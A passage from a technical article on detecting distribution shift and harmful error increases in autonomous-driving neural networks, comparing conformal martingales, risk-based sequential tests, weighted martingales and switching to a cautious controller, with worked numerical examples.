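Even a correct alarm shows only that the images have changed. The driving network may still work well on the new images, or its errors may be too small to cause a crash.

### The painted-line trial

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both of their monitors on an attack against a driving network that comes with CARLA. The network learned from 14 hours of human driving and converts camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. The attacker paints two black lines on the road to steer the car off its route during a right turn. The positions and angles of the lines varied across 105 simulated drives, 69 of which ended in a crash.

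The method detected the attack lines in all 105 drives, but 36 of those drives, about a third, ended without a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave to further research whether images alone can separate the harmless attacks from the dangerous ones. Their scores measure how unfamiliar an image is, and a pattern that turns the wheel by two degrees can be as unfamiliar as one that turns it by twenty. A saliency-weighted score might ignore lines that the network ignores, but it couldn't tell a small steering error from a large one.

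Cai and Koutsoukos report no false-alarm count for drives without painted lines. A monitor whose alarm was always on would also have flagged all 105, so the trial doesn't show that the monitors can tell attacked drives from clean ones. Clean drives would have been a demanding test because, with only 127 calibration images and ten frames a second, the uncorrected formula would produce a p-value of zero about once every 13 seconds of normal driving. Cai and Koutsoukos also published no detection delays for the trial, so it isn't clear how much time the alarms left before the crashes.

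### Harmless shifts and invisible dangers

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that a shift's appearance is a poor predictor of its effect on the error rate. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and altered the test images. Moving the digits within the image arguably looked like the mildest change, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points.

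They also added three levels of fog to small photographs. The model gave each photograph a set of possible labels that was supposed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. When a drop of five points was tolerated, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less damage when the sets were larger, so the same fog can be harmful or harmless depending on how precise the output has to be.

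Danger can also increase while the images look normal. A vehicle half the usual size at 20 m fills about as much of the image as an ordinary one at 40 m, so a network that judges distance by apparent size could report 40 m. On black ice, the car could slide into the obstacle even if the distance estimate were perfect.

### Testing whether the error rate has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing the errors directly. The developer chooses a loss, such as 1 when the distance estimate is off by more than 5 m and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the risk. If $R_S$ is the risk under training conditions and $R_T$ the risk on the road, the null hypothesis is

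$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. A shift that stays within the tolerance counts as benign, and the test should ignore it.

Neither risk is known exactly, so the test uses a confidence bound for each. An upper bound $U_S$ on the training risk comes from labeled images held back before deployment. A lower bound $L_t$ on the road risk uses all the losses up to frame t and holds at every frame simultaneously. The alarm sounds when

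$$L_t>U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, an alarm can occur only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound is wrong with probability at most 0.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

The loss must have a fixed maximum, and the choice of that maximum matters. Suppose the developer uses the distance error itself, with a maximum of 100 m, and estimates the training risk from 2,040 independent images. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, then adds a margin of

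$$100\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 2040}}\approx 3.6\text{ m},$$

more than six times the braking network's average error of 0.56 m. Capping the loss at 10 m reduces the margin to 0.36 m. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses can be much tighter.

The losses must be independent, but their distribution may change from frame to frame. When it does, the test concerns the average risk since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the network misjudges 5% of frames during an hour of normal driving and 30% once heavy rain starts, and the developer tolerates 10%. The running average takes another 15 minutes to pass 10%, even if every frame's risk is known exactly. Starting a new test at every frame avoids this delay from averaging, but the guarantee then covers only the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) studies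 another way to detect a late rise in risk, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises.

Video violates the independence assumption here too, since a car waiting at a red light could record the same error hundreds of times.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that conformal martingales are a poor substitute for this test. In one simulation, the mix of two classes drifted slowly, either within a range that hardly affected accuracy or within one that reduced it substantially. The martingales behaved similarly in both cases, even though their scores used the true labels. In another simulation, they missed a harmful shift present from the first observation. The second result matters less for driving, because a driving monitor has a calibration set from before the shift, whereas those martingales started without reference data.

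### Where the true answers come from

To calculate the braking network's loss, the monitor needs the true distance to the obstacle. Radar or lidar could measure it immediately, but if that measurement is reliable, the controller could use it instead of the camera's estimate. Without such a sensor, the car could stop behind a stationary obstacle and then work out the distance at each earlier frame by adding the distance travelled since that frame to the remaining gap. These labels would come too late to use on the current drive, though they could help on the next one.

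Steering is harder to label because several angles may be safe at the same moment. A human driver's steering can serve as a reference, but only while the human is driving. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows labels to arrive late or in batches, but any wait for them adds to the detection delay.

Prediction-powered methods need fewer true labels because they fill in most of the labels with a model's predictions and use a small set of true labels to correct the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to the average risk over the whole monitoring period. A car would still need some true labels from the new conditions, because a model that predicts distances well in light rain may fail in the same downpour as the braking network.

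Luo and colleagues object that a monitor of this kind may warn only after performance has suffered. Their example is a bolt that slowly loosens but keeps working until it falls out. The error rate stays flat until then, but a monitor of the inputs might have detected the loosening earlier. They also point out that average performance can stay the same while failures move to more critical situations. An 11 m error matters far more when the obstacle is 15 m away than when it is 90 m away, so a loss for braking should give more weight to errors close to the obstacle.

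### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* is designed to detect shifts as quickly as conformal martingales do, without raising an alarm for every harmless change. It distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer doesn't, while in concept shift that relation changes. More drizzle than usual is a covariate shift if the network's errors on drizzly images stay the same. The undersized vehicle is closer to a concept shift, since a similar image now corresponds to a different distance.

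The method adapts to covariate shift by giving each calibration image a weight w, which says how much more common such images are now than in the calibration data. In its ordinary, non-randomised form, the weighted p-value is

$$p=\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i:\,a_i\ge a_{\text{new}}}w_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_i w_i}.$$

The score a is usually the size of the prediction error. Suppose the calibration set has 80 dry images and 20 drizzly ones, but 60% of the current frames are drizzly. Each drizzly image gets a weight of 3 and each dry one a weight of 0.5. If 8 drizzly and 2 dry images have larger errors than a new drizzly frame, the frame's unweighted p-value is 11/101, or about 0.11. Its weighted p-value is 28/103, or about 0.27, because the comparison is now mostly with other drizzly images.

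The method runs two martingales in parallel. The first is computed from the inputs alone, and when it grows large enough, the method starts estimating weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The second is computed from the weighted p-values of the prediction errors. If only the input martingale grows, the shift is probably benign. If both grow, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to compensate. If only the error martingale grows, the likely cause is a concept shift.

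In a test on small photographs, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm when a slight change in brightness affected fewer than half of the images. The weighted martingale raised no alarm for that change, but it did raise one when a severe change affected 70% of the images.

*WATCH* also compares the weighted martingale with the error-rate tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas on concept shifts in three tabular data sets. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations. The plain methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the restarted ones had an average run length of 20,000.

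| Data | Martingale, plain | Error-rate test, plain | Martingale, restarted | Error-rate test, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The plain martingale was at least three times as fast. Restarting removed most of that advantage. On the bicycle data the two methods were practically equal, although *WATCH* describes the restarted martingale as significantly faster.

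An extreme shift doesn't always trigger the alarm. If the classifier separates the new frames perfectly from the old ones, a new frame gets almost all of the weight. Its randomised p-value is then little more than the random number used to break ties, so the error martingale doesn't tend to grow. The input martingale should still grow, but without growth in the error martingale, the method would classify the shift as benign.

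The false-alarm guarantee is also narrower than earlier versions of *WATCH* claimed. Those versions said that the weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are correct. The current version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds a condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Video violates this condition because the next frame depends mostly on the latest one. The practical version of the method also fixes the calibration set once adaptation begins, which again makes the p-values dependent. It also estimates the weights, which the theorem assumes are exact. Its main scores are prediction errors, so it needs true labels, as the error-rate test does.

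### Switching to a cautious controller

*Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) tests an alarm that switches the car to a more cautious controller in simulated encounters with a pedestrian. Ten small neural networks predict the pedestrian's next position from its previous 14 positions. The nonconformity score measures how much their predictions differ, and it tends to be higher when the pedestrian behaves unlike anyone in the training data.

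While the score is low, the car plans around the predicted path. When the score exceeds its threshold, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 m/s. After one second, those places form a circle with a radius of 4.5 m. The car checks the score about five times a second and returns to normal planning when the score falls.

The calibration set contains one randomly chosen moment from each of 100 recorded pedestrian paths. The threshold is the 97th smallest score, so the false-alarm probability is 4/101, or about 4% per check. At that rate, the car would switch unnecessarily about once every five seconds. This is tolerable because the car can switch back at the next check, but it would not be if each alarm meant an emergency stop.

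Contreras and colleagues ran ten encounters with normal pedestrians and ten in which the pedestrian suddenly ran at the car to force a collision. The switching car never hit anyone, and it got past the pedestrian in 60% of the normal runs. A car that relied only on predictions got past in 70%, but had collisions when the pedestrian ran at it. A car that was always cautious had no collisions but never reached its goal. Because there were only ten forced encounters, the switching car's true collision rate in such encounters could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

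The detector raised false alarms in 12 of 270 normal checks (4.4%), close to the calibrated rate. It missed the changed behaviour in 20 of 230 checks (8.7%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned towards the car. There were ten runs, so the detector missed both checks in every run. The cautious controller therefore took over roughly half a second late each time, and a car at its starting speed of 10 m/s covers about 5 m in that time.

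Contreras and colleagues limit the conformal guarantee to false positives, so it does not cover that delay. Safety after the switch depends on other assumptions, including the pedestrian's maximum speed and accurate knowledge of the pedestrian's position. The car must also still have a safe manoeuvre available when it switches. In the braking example, a fallback that used the same faulty distance estimate would offer no protection.

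### False alarms and crashes

A false-alarm guarantee covers only one part of the crash risk, which is the sum

$$P(\text{crash, shift})+P(\text{crash, no shift, no alarm})+P(\text{crash, no shift, false alarm}).$$

If the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% per drive, the last term is at most 1%. The guarantee doesn't limit the other two terms.

The first term depends heavily on what the car was doing before the alarm. Suppose a car starts 97.56 m from the obstacle at 96.84 km/h, as in the normal braking run, and can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. The rain setting passes 20 after two seconds, and the alarm comes 20 frames later, at three seconds. If the car has slowed evenly, as in the normal run, it still has about 34 m left and needs 15 m to stop. But if the network has overestimated the distance so much that the car hasn't braked at all, it has 17 m left and needs 45 m. To stop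 in time, that car would have had to start braking within 1.9 seconds, before the rain counted as out-of-distribution.
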